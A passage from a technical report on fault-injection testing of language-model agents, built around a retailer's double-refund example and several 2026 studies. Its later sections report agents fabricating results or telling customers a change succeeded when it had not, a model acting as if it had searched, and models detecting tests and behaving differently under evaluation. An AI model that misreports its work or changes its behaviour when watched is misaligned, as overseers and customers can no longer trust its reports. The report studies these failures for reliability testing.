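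| Faults with a shared cause | Hours with both faults | If 15% of those hours fail | If 20% fail | If 26% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 6.7 million | 5 million | 3.8 million |
| 5% | 0.0051% | 131,000 | 98,000 | 76,000 |
| One third | 0.033% | 20,000 | 15,000 | 11,500 |

The estimate varies by a factor of less than two across each row and by a factor of more than 300 down each column. More sandbox runs would narrow only the range across each row. To narrow the range down each column, the retailer needs better information about how often faults coincide, such as a list of what the two services share or incident data pooled with other companies.

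Aircraft designers have much better data of this kind. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers built their models of how aircraft meet from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The retailer should likewise preserve the relationships in its own records. If the payment service is usually slow when traffic is heavy, sampling delays and traffic levels independently would underestimate how often the dangerous combination occurs.

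The conditional failure rate is useful even when we don't know how often the faults coincide. If a fix lowers the rate from 20% to 2% without changing how often the faults coincide, it removes 90% of these failures in operation, whether they happen every two years or every 500. All of this assumes that the twin fails as often as the real system would under the same faults. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report simulated failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

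### When no run fails

If a pair of faults causes no failures in 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the limit falls to about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs.

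Only runs in which the intended conditions occurred count towards n. If the agent encountered the outdated policy copy in 100 of 300 failure-free runs, the upper bound on the failure rate per encounter is 3% instead of 1%. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester would have noticed a failure.

The bound applies to the failure rate when both faults are present, so it must also be multiplied by how often they occur together. If they occur together in 0.0051% of hours, 300 one-hour runs without a failure support an upper bound of about one failure in two million operating hours. If a third of faults have a shared cause, the bound rises to one failure in 300,000 hours.

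### Importance sampling

A tester who wants an operating rate could let faults occur in the sandbox as often as in reality, but nearly all runs would then be uneventful. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than in reality, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

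estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum, over all failed runs, of P/Q

N is the number of runs, P is the probability of that run's conditions in operation, and Q is their probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of the retailer's rule updates normally arrive late, but the tester delays half of all updates. Each failure with a late update then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If 1,000 runs include 500 late updates and 100 of these lead to a double refund, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would have produced about ten late updates and two failures, too few for a reliable estimate.

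If one of the 500 runs with an on-time update also fails, its weight is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, so this single run adds almost 0.2 percentage points to the estimate and doubles it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse when the test distribution makes failures that matter in operation too unlikely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a practical number of runs may also contain none of those failures. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

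Q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. Kim and colleagues also limit the weights with defensive sampling, which draws some of the runs from the operating distribution. If a fifth of the runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed five.

To choose Q, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards conditions that have caused failures. They tested three small language models on mathematics questions with varying names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated, with 82% of one model's errors on one question occurring when a certain fraction was 2/7. For the same precision, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling in the best case, but less than four times fewer in another. The method needs some failures to learn from, and they left out combinations of model and question with too few.

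When early runs produce no failures, subset simulation can help. It divides a rare event into a series of more common steps and estimates the probability of each from runs that have completed the previous one. For example, if 1% of payments lose their confirmation, 30% of those lead to a second request before the new rule arrives, and 10% of those requests succeed, the double-refund rate is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03%.

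If the retailer changes only how often faults occur, it doesn't need to know the probabilities inside its language model. The model then responds to given conditions in the same way in the test and in operation, so its probabilities cancel out of P/Q. But calculating the weights requires P, the real frequency of each combination of faults, which importance sampling cannot provide. The tester should store every run's conditions and recalculate the estimate for several plausible frequencies, without new runs.

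## What fault injection has found in language-model agents

In 2026, researchers injected faults into language-model agents in tens of thousands of test runs. Most experiments gave an agent a task, broke one thing and checked whether the agent still finished correctly. The experiments provide good evidence about single faults, but only a few cover combined faults or a shared dependency.

### The experiments

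Four of the main studies inject faults at the tool call. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *ReliabilityBench* uses simulated tools, while Kaynar and colleagues ran RetryRealistic on real files and databases. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a program for managing software projects.

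The other three studies inject faults elsewhere. AgentChaos, described in *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, changes the responses that agents get from the model service. *When Messages Go Wrong* disturbs messages between agents. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) disturbs agents that work out value-added tax (VAT) on cross-border sales.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Size | Measure |
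|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B | 25 tasks using public tool servers | 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults | Score out of 10 from a judging model |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping | 1,280 runs | Correct final state |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 tasks with files, databases and web requests | 2,100 runs with faults | Answer correct, fabricated or honestly missing |
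| Gupta | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1; later GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Creating an issue and a report in GitLab | 1,944 runs in the main comparison | Correct final state, and all required steps |
| AgentChaos | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Seed-1.8 | Programming, mathematics and general knowledge | 65 fault settings, five agent systems | Fall in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt |
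| *When Messages Go Wrong* | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 100 web, programming and office tasks | Over 29,000 runs | Task success, often including proper evidence |
| Santos | One lower-cost model | 40 invented VAT cases | 3,000 runs in the fault tests | Every field of the tax decision correct |

Only Gupta tested models close to the strongest available in late 2026. The DeepSeek V4 and Qwen models are recent but small or inexpensive, and most of the others are at least a generation old. Current models therefore probably recover more often than these studies found. The findings about which faults are hard to notice should remain accurate for longer, because they depend partly on what information the fault leaves the agent.

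### Why the measured damage varies so much

Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on failures reported in the code repositories of 1,774 MCP tool servers. They had a language model sort 57,240 discussion threads from these repositories, and about 13,800 described a failure they could imitate. They then injected faults in the same proportions as in those threads: about 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% delays or missing replies. Three agent programs ran each of the 25 tasks three times with each model, under three conditions: without the injector, with the injector idle, and with faults.

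The mean score for completing the task fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 88% to 97% of the faulty runs, depending on the program and model, still ended normally, so a tester who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. In 12% of the runs no fault took effect, and excluding those runs, the drop was 67%.

The faults in ReliabilityBench did far less harm. With 17.5% of tool calls set to fail, agents still passed between 94% and 99% of runs, depending on the type of fault. Three differences between the studies probably explain most of this gap:

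- **Persistence.** In MCP-Injector's fault mix, 91% of faults were permanent, so a retry could not clear them. Many of ReliabilityBench's faults were timeouts and rate limits that a retry could get past.
- **Exposure.** ReliabilityBench's tasks needed only two to five tool calls on average. A task with four calls had a 54% chance of meeting any fault at all (1 − 0.825⁴).
- **Measure.** ReliabilityBench checked whether the final state was right, for example whether the calendar contained the meeting. MCP-Injector's judging model also took marks off for partly finished work.

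Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile because people report lasting bugs more often than passing ones. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect were transient or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about brief disturbances. The retailer should test both brief and lasting faults. A payment service that fails for a second tests whether the agents retry sensibly, while one that refuses every request tests whether they stop and tell the customer that the payment failed.

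The damage also depends on whether the agent can do without the tool. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by 19% on a unit-conversion task. In one run with injected faults, the agent did every conversion from memory, and the judging model gave it 9.3 for completion and 1.2 for its choice of tools. Memory cannot replace a payment service, however, and a judge that rewards plausible answers could give high marks to an agent that only claims to have sent a refund.

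Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that makes such results easier to compare:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, with a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% gets the same score, 0.75, as one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30%, so a tester should report both accuracies as well as the ratio. Capping the ratio at 1 can also hide an improvement. In Santos's study, one design's accuracy rose from 72% to 88% after a forced timeout, because the restart gave it further attempts at the whole task, using almost three times the usual number of tokens. The capped ratio would be 1, the same as if the timeout had no effect.

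Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. This doesn't rule out an improvement in fault tolerance, because fault robustness makes up only one ninth of their overall reliability score. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and fault robustness is one of three parts of robustness. If a model's fault robustness doubled from 0.5 to 1, its overall score would rise by less than 0.06.

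### Faults that raise no error

Agents usually notice a fault that produces an error message. In 1,920 trials with six models, Kraishan found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where none existed. Asking agents to check the result after every call did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of fault.

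Kaynar and colleagues looked at what happens next. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Fabrication occurred in 17.3% of all runs with faults, but the rate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
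|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's response affects how often agents fabricate answers. They kept the tasks and injection point the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after receiving partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. This is stronger evidence than the table, where the faults also affected different tools and tasks.

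Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't prove that retrying prevents fabrication, because an agent that retries has already noticed a problem, whereas one that receives partial data has no reason to try again.

The same difficulty limits the remedies. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor combining a stronger model with ordinary code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tool outputs. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. A total calculated correctly from half the rows can pass such a check. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall and did not help with partial data. It would be safer for the retailer's orders database to return the number of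 items an order should contain along with the items. The agent loop could then reject an incomplete response before the model reads it.

Faults in messages between agents can also go unnoticed. *When Messages Go Wrong* examined 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records. In 20.7% of them, the work continued without any immediate sign of trouble. This happened in 76.2% of the failed runs where a message arrived without required information, but in none where the final evidence never arrived. AgentChaos found a similar pattern at the model service. Cutting off the model's response at 30% of its length did the most damage, yet the diagnostic methods tested recognised this fault only 4.3% of the time.

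In the table above, agents got the right answer least often when they were denied permission, because many tasks then became nearly impossible. They got it most often on timeouts, which could clear on a retry. Partial data led to the most wrong answers that looked right. These results do not mean that silent faults always do more harm than explicit errors. A study that counts only completed tasks can rank the faults differently from one that counts false claims, and both rankings can be correct.

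The ranking of faults also depends on the task. *When Messages Go Wrong* compared altered and missing message content in the same group of agents. Altered content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail, against 53.0% for missing content. In programming tasks, altered content caused 3.1% of runs to fail and missing content 100%. The difference is partly due to scoring, because some tasks required the final decision to rest on properly delivered evidence. One run failed even though the agents gave the expected answer, because the message supporting it lacked three required fields. The retailer would likewise have to decide whether a correct refund counts as a success if the reviewer never saw the complaint.

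### The final state and the steps that led to it

Gupta's experiments measure the outcome and the procedure separately. Each agent had to read some files, look at existing GitLab issues, create one new issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. The prompt supplied the exact wording of the issue and report, so the agent only had to carry out the steps.

Both measures, correct final state and full success, were available for 1,879 runs in the main comparison. In 318 of them, GitLab ended in the correct state but the agent had not met the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading. Even without faults, GPT-4.1 fully succeeded in only 17 of 32 runs under one set of conditions, although it reached the correct state in all 32. A tester who measured full success only in runs with faults would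 have blamed the faults for failures that also happen without them.

The experiment mainly tested whether advice helps agents recover. When an agent tried to finish too early, the surrounding software could send either a neutral reminder to take another turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task incomplete if any remained blocked. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 matched pairs in which only the run with the neutral reminder succeeded, the fault was a rate limit of one or five seconds. The advised agents stopped and reported failure, although a short wait would have been enough.

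For the other two models in the main comparison, the difference was too small to interpret. But the result was similar in a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, where the advised agent did worse in 17 of 215 matched pairs and better in none. All 17 losses involved bursts of server errors. Gupta later revised the recovery policy, and the new advice helped GPT-4o mini. The retailer should therefore test recovery instructions as it would test code, with both brief and permanent faults. An instruction that sensibly stops an agent after its permissions are withdrawn may also make it give up during a five-second delay.

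### Larger models or better designs

MCP-Injector provides the most direct test of model size because its two models belong to the same family. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The estimated difference in this share was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The study therefore detected no benefit from size, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a serious disadvantage.

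The larger model also finished fewer of its runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, though about half of that gap was present in runs without faults. When it finished, it scored slightly higher, 3.68 against 3.26. It encountered more faults per run, which may have slowed it down, since nearly all of its unfinished runs had reached the time limit.

Kaynar and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their agents recovered correctly in 18.9% of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, 33.0% with Llama-3.1-70B and 67.6% with DeepSeek-V4. These are absolute success rates, so they also reflect how well each model does the task without a fault. Iannillo and colleagues' ratio removes that effect. DeepSeek-V4 is also newer than the Llama models and trained to reason at length, so size is not the only difference. RetryRealistic includes a planned way around each fault, which a capable model can find, whereas a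 permanent error from MCP-Injector may leave none.

Newer models also did better in Gupta's later experiments. Each condition included 84 runs that an agent could complete despite the fault. GPT-4o mini reached the correct state in 72 of these with neutral feedback, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 and GPT-6.1 Sol in all 83 with a known result. These results suggest that current models handle brief, clearly reported faults well and that testers will learn more from harder cases. They don't rank the models precisely, because the tasks were simple and the settings differed between models.

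An agent that often recovers from faults may still fabricate answers when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 62.9% of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but fabricated an answer in 19.0%, more than three times DeepSeek-V4's rate. For refunds, the fabrication rate may matter more, because staff can deal with a failure if the agent reports that it could not reach the payment service.

Several studies conclude that the design of an agent system matters more than the model. In AgentChaos's tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, MapCoder, which passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, lost between 46 and 49 percentage points with each of the four models. Three other systems lost between 15 and 24 points. AgentChaos states that the systems rank in the same order for all four models, but its figures support this only for MapCoder's last place. MAD, in which agents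 debate an answer, had the largest loss of the other three systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with GPT-5.2.

*MAS-FIRE* (2026) also found that systems whose agents check and revise their work in a loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that made straight-line workflows collapse. A loop gives the system another chance to obtain what it lost. Such a chance also mattered in *When Messages Go Wrong*, where two of the three workflows completed about 3% of tasks under faults and the third, called Flat, completed 53%. Flat had an extra connection that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision, and the injector put no faults into that connection. When the ordinary evidence message failed to arrive, Flat's success rate was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two. When the fault struck before the worker had produced any evidence, the difference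 was less than one point. Flat's advantage therefore came from the second copy of the evidence, and a flat design without one might do no better than the other two workflows.

Extra steps can also spread a fault. Santos divided the VAT task among one, two, three or five workers under a coordinator, then replaced one worker's output with a false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with a single worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with several, because later workers accepted the false record as fact. Accuracy fell by only 19.5 points for an agent without a coordinator, but this comparison is unfair because the injector altered that agent's record after the agent had made all its decisions.

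The evidence on other designs is weaker. ReliabilityBench reports that ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, against 35 of 52 for Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its own mistakes. That difference could easily be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents built with LangChain lost less than those built with two other programs. But the LangChain agents averaged only 2.3 faults per run, against 8.6 for one of the other two, so they may have lost less because they met fewer faults, not because they handled errors better.

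### Tests with more than one fault

Only a few of these experiments test combined faults or a shared dependency, and in each case the faults affect a single service or channel. None combines faults in two services, as the retailer's double refund requires. SREGym's retry storm and Xu's crash tests do not fill this gap, because neither had live agents sending the requests that failed.

ReliabilityBench tested agents with a mixture of faults, but its injector chose at most one fault for each call, so it did not combine faults within a call. It ran 80 tests in each of four conditions, and the pass rates were 98.75% with timeouts only, 93.75% with rate limits only, 97.5% with partial responses only and 96.25% with the mixture. Because the mixture did better than rate limits alone, ReliabilityBench suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt. A simpler explanation is that the mixture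 contained fewer rate limits, since the overall fault rate was the same. The mixture's pass rate is close to the average of the other three, 96.7%, and differs from the rate for rate limits alone by only two tests.

AgentChaos comes closer to testing coupled failures, with eight settings that it calls compound. One delays the model's response and then returns an error. Another cuts the response short and marks it as having reached the length limit. A third removes the model's tool requests and adds a message from a content filter. Others, such as a slow response with nothing else wrong, would count as single faults under this report's definitions. All eight alter the responses of the model service, so they show what happens when one component fails in a complicated way.

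AgentChaos reports that compound faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86.36 percentage points, compared with up to 62.39 points for a fault repeated on every call. It concludes that combining faults amplifies the damage. But a single fault early in a run lowered the success rate of pipeline systems like MapCoder by up to 83.87 points, almost as much as the worst compound fault. Comparing the worst case in each group cannot establish that faults interact. Testing for an interaction between two faults requires four matched sets of runs, with neither fault, only the first, only the second, and both.

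Santos's study includes an outage of a shared tool that looks up tax rates. In 8 of the 40 cases, the tool returned an error the first time an agent called it and worked from then on. In each of the five designs, at least 39 of the 40 affected runs still produced a result that passed validation, and average accuracy did not clearly change. The failure, which Santos calls correlated, was correlated only in that every design had the same error in the same cases. Each run had its own isolated process, so no two runs waited for the tool at the same time, and their retries could not overload it.

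The averages could also hide some harm, because they include the 32 cases without an outage. A fall of four points across all 40 cases could mean a fall of 20 points in the eight affected ones. Passing validation also does not prove that a result is right, since most of the runs with a false record passed and were wrong. The test is good evidence that agents can get past one brief error. To learn about a real shared outage, a tester would have to make the tool fail for many agents at once and keep it down long enough for their retries to build up.

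Gupta's experiments include the closest match to the retailer's problem. In one condition, GitLab carries out a change but the agent never receives the response. In another, the agent also gets out-of-date data when it next reads from GitLab, so the change appears not to have happened. An agent that relies on this data may repeat the change. With feedback that included the missing issue number, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 46 of 48 runs across the two conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed all of its runs in both. However, Gupta's software kept its own record of completed changes and prevented duplicates, and an agent without that protection could do much worse.

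*When Messages Go Wrong* provides the clearest finding about a shared cause. Its 1,098 further runs tested ways to protect agents from communication faults, including recovering lost evidence from another source. Recovery worked as long as one route to the evidence was unaffected, but failed when the same fault reached every route. The retailer could have the same problem if its agents checked a refund's status through the connection that had just lost the confirmation. The status check would work in a test that dropped a single reply, but a fault in the whole connection would block both the confirmation and the check.

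Single-fault tests cannot detect such differences. Suppose one version of the refund system gives each retry a new reference number, and an otherwise identical version reuses the original. Neither a lost confirmation nor a late rule causes a double refund on its own, so both versions pass both single-fault tests. When the two faults occur together, the version with new reference numbers pays $360 and the other pays $180.

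## Where sandbox results fail to carry over to operation

Suppose the retailer runs both faults together in its twin, and the version of the refund system that reuses reference numbers pays $180 every time. This result holds for the real business only if the twin matches it in everything that affected the outcome, and the two can differ in several ways.

### Scale and timing

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new monitoring program. Engineers had tried it the day before on a staging cluster, a group of machines set aside for tests, and had seen no problem. The program's configuration made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages the cluster, and each request used more computing resources in a larger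 cluster. In clusters with thousands of machines, these requests overwhelmed the control plane.

If the work needed to handle a request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would put 10,000 times as much load on its control plane as a cluster of 50.

DNS caching also hid the problem. OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, which needed the control plane, but each machine cached recent DNS answers for about 20 minutes. Engineers therefore applied the change to nearly every cluster before customers noticed anything. When the caches expired, the extra DNS lookups added to the load. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the program, and the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover.

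A twin smaller than the real system can reveal this kind of growth. Suppose each refund agent reads a list of all active agents from the policy service when it starts. Ten agents read 100 entries between them, 20 read 400 and 40 read 1,600. The tester can see that the load quadruples whenever the number of agents doubles, and can predict that 1,000 agents will read a million entries.

Extrapolating a trend from smaller tests only works if the tester measures the right load. OpenAI had checked processor and memory use in all its clusters, but not the load on the control plane's servers. A trend also doesn't show a sudden limit in advance, such as a maximum number of connections, so the tester has to look up such limits or run some tests at full size.

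To reveal delayed symptoms, both the test and the pauses between stages of a rollout have to outlast the longest cache.

### Idealised faults

An injected fault usually starts at a known moment and behaves the same way every time. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) lists this among the limitations of a system that monitors the health of groups of agents. Liu injected five kinds of fault in a sandbox, from exhausted resources to a cascading failure, and the system's 100-point health score fell by 6.8 to 18.2 points.

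Liu warns that the drops in production may differ systematically from those in the sandbox. Real faults are more random and ambiguous, and the sandbox had a different load, network layout and amount of data. It also left out human causes, such as operators' mistakes and policy changes by outside companies. The study cannot show how large the difference is, because 15 days of real operation produced only two severe events for comparison.

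Testers can make the faults they inject more irregular. In the refund test, they could draw payment delays from those recorded during the service's slow hours, drop some confirmations and delay others, and have a simulated operator restart the wrong policy copy. This takes more runs, but a result that holds across many irregular versions of a fault is less likely to depend on the details of one.

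Simulated customers are idealised too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people on retail tasks. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Compared with real people, they made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Agents' success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which simulator played the customer.

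Simulated customers are a poor guide to how often real ones lose patience and write again, so the tester should take that figure from the retailer's records. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes as a general rule that a result obtained with one stand-in for people applies only to that stand-in until evidence from real people or other stand-ins supports a broader claim.

### Drift

The payment company may reword its timeout message the day after the retailer checks its clone. The clone will still pass its tests, but agents in operation will read a different message.

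Customers' behaviour changes as well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next response, and counts the bad ones. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The public conversations' age may explain the larger error, though they also came from a different group of users. Rates of misbehaviour varied even while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

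The remedy is to repeat the comparison between the twin and the real service. Every night, a script could send the real payment service a few harmless requests, such as status checks on old refunds and deliberately invalid requests, and compare the replies with the twin's. The retailer would then learn of a reworded message within a day. The script would not detect a lower capacity limit or a change in how the service handles repeated payments.

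Singh and colleagues point out that a live data feed can make a twin look current even when the source or calibration of the data has changed. Every test result should therefore carry the date of the last comparison and the versions of the software and model. The retailer should repeat the test when any of these versions changes. AWS recommends running fault-injection experiments at least once a month and blocking the release of new software that fails them.

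### Faults nobody thought of

Testers can inject only faults they have thought of or that their search method can express. OpenAI's engineers missed the load on the control plane because they were worried about processor time and memory. Google's staged rollout in 2025 never ran the faulty code.

According to AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, testers most often miss disruptions to the business process, such as another team changing its data format or an approval taking longer than usual. Every service still responds and the agent's code is intact, but the outcome is wrong. At the retailer, the finance department might decide that refunds above $150 need a second signature. "Approved" would then no longer mean that the agent may pay, and a list of timeouts and network errors would not include this change.

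AWS advises adding a test after every incident and reviewing the scenarios each quarter. This prevents repeats, but only after the first failure has caused damage. Another approach is to run a large sample of ordinary traffic and look for anything strange. Williams and colleagues found that this would have revealed, before release, that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

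A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million (1 − e^(−0.1)), and many coupled failures are at least as rare.

Checking outcomes as well as known faults also helps. The rule "no customer receives more than they are owed" will catch a double refund whatever caused it. The retailer can apply the same check in operation, where it will sometimes catch a combination that no tester imagined.

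### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may work out that it is in a sandbox and behave differently there. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use, based on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best, and later models may do better still.

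Williams and colleagues found a wider gap with GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classified as tests at least 98.9% of runs from every group of standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Both experiments asked the model directly. It is less clear whether agents consider the possibility of being tested unprompted and act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not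 One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

This research is mostly about safety-related behaviour such as deception, rather than how often an agent repeats a payment. In reliability tests, much of the system behaves the same whether or not the model suspects a test. A queue still overflows at the same length, and a cached approval still expires at the same time. Results that depend on the model's choices are at risk, and could understate or overstate how often failures occur. An agent that suspects a test may check a refund's status more carefully than usual, or it may retry freely because no real money is involved.

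The effect on a retry-storm test could be large. Suppose that when every attempt times out, agents make 2.6 attempts per refund in operation but only 1.4 in a sandbox they recognise. With a capacity of 150 requests a second, a tester using the sandbox figure would conclude that an overload can sustain itself only above 107 new refunds a second (150 ÷ 1.4). The retailer's normal 100 would look safe, but the true threshold would be about 58 (150 ÷ 2.6).

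Testers can remove many of the clues that an environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat whose agents noticed placeholder names, timestamps that counted up from zero, and two successive readings with the same timestamp. After the researchers corrected the simulator, the word "simulation" and its variants appeared in only three reports across 672 runs, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them. The paper notes that this result covers only what the agents wrote and cannot guarantee that they believed the habitat was real.

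Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate software tools. At first, a judging model mistook the simulated runs for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

The task itself can contain clues that the agent is being tested, which *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) separates from clues caused by an unrealistic environment. For example, a refund that involves both a lost confirmation and an outdated rule may look contrived because the combination is so rare.

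The retailer can check whether its agents retry differently in the sandbox. Its traces from operation already contain ordinary timeouts, so it can compare the average number of attempts agents made after those with the average after similar timeouts in the twin. If the averages match, agents probably retry the same way in both settings, at least after a single fault.

### What the agent knew when it failed

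A failed run can also be misread. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into simulated retail and airline tasks. In one task, a customer asks to change a flight reservation. The tool reports success, but the injector has blocked the change. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, and *SSCBench* uses only cases in which the agent can discover the fault before relying on the false report.

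Five agent configurations produced 141 usable runs with this fault. In 101 of them, the agent acted as if the change had been made, for example by telling the customer it had. The table totals the results by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation.

| When the agent saw the contrary evidence | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
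| After first using it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

In most of the failures behind the overall rate of 72%, the agent had not seen the contrary evidence when it acted. The agent relied on the false report and eventually saw the evidence in 44 runs, but it saw the evidence in time in only 17 of them. In the other 84 failures, it acted before looking or never looked. The agent loop could address those 84 by rereading the record automatically after every change. That would not be enough for the 17, where the agent had already read the correct record.

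The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, but relied on the false report in one of them. DeepSeek-v4-pro never checked the reservation in 30 runs, so its runs did not test how it handles contrary evidence.

In a separate comparison of 115 matched runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. The number of agents that saw the evidence in time fell from 54 to zero, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. If the twin's clone of the payment service omits a hint that the real service gives, such as "check status before retrying", the twin could therefore produce failures that would be much less common in operation.

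In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end, but it had already told the customer something untrue or acted on it. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected itself, and whether anyone undid the effects. In the double-refund test, the tester should also record whether the agent had read the first refund's status before requesting the second.

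### Validating a twin for a stated purpose

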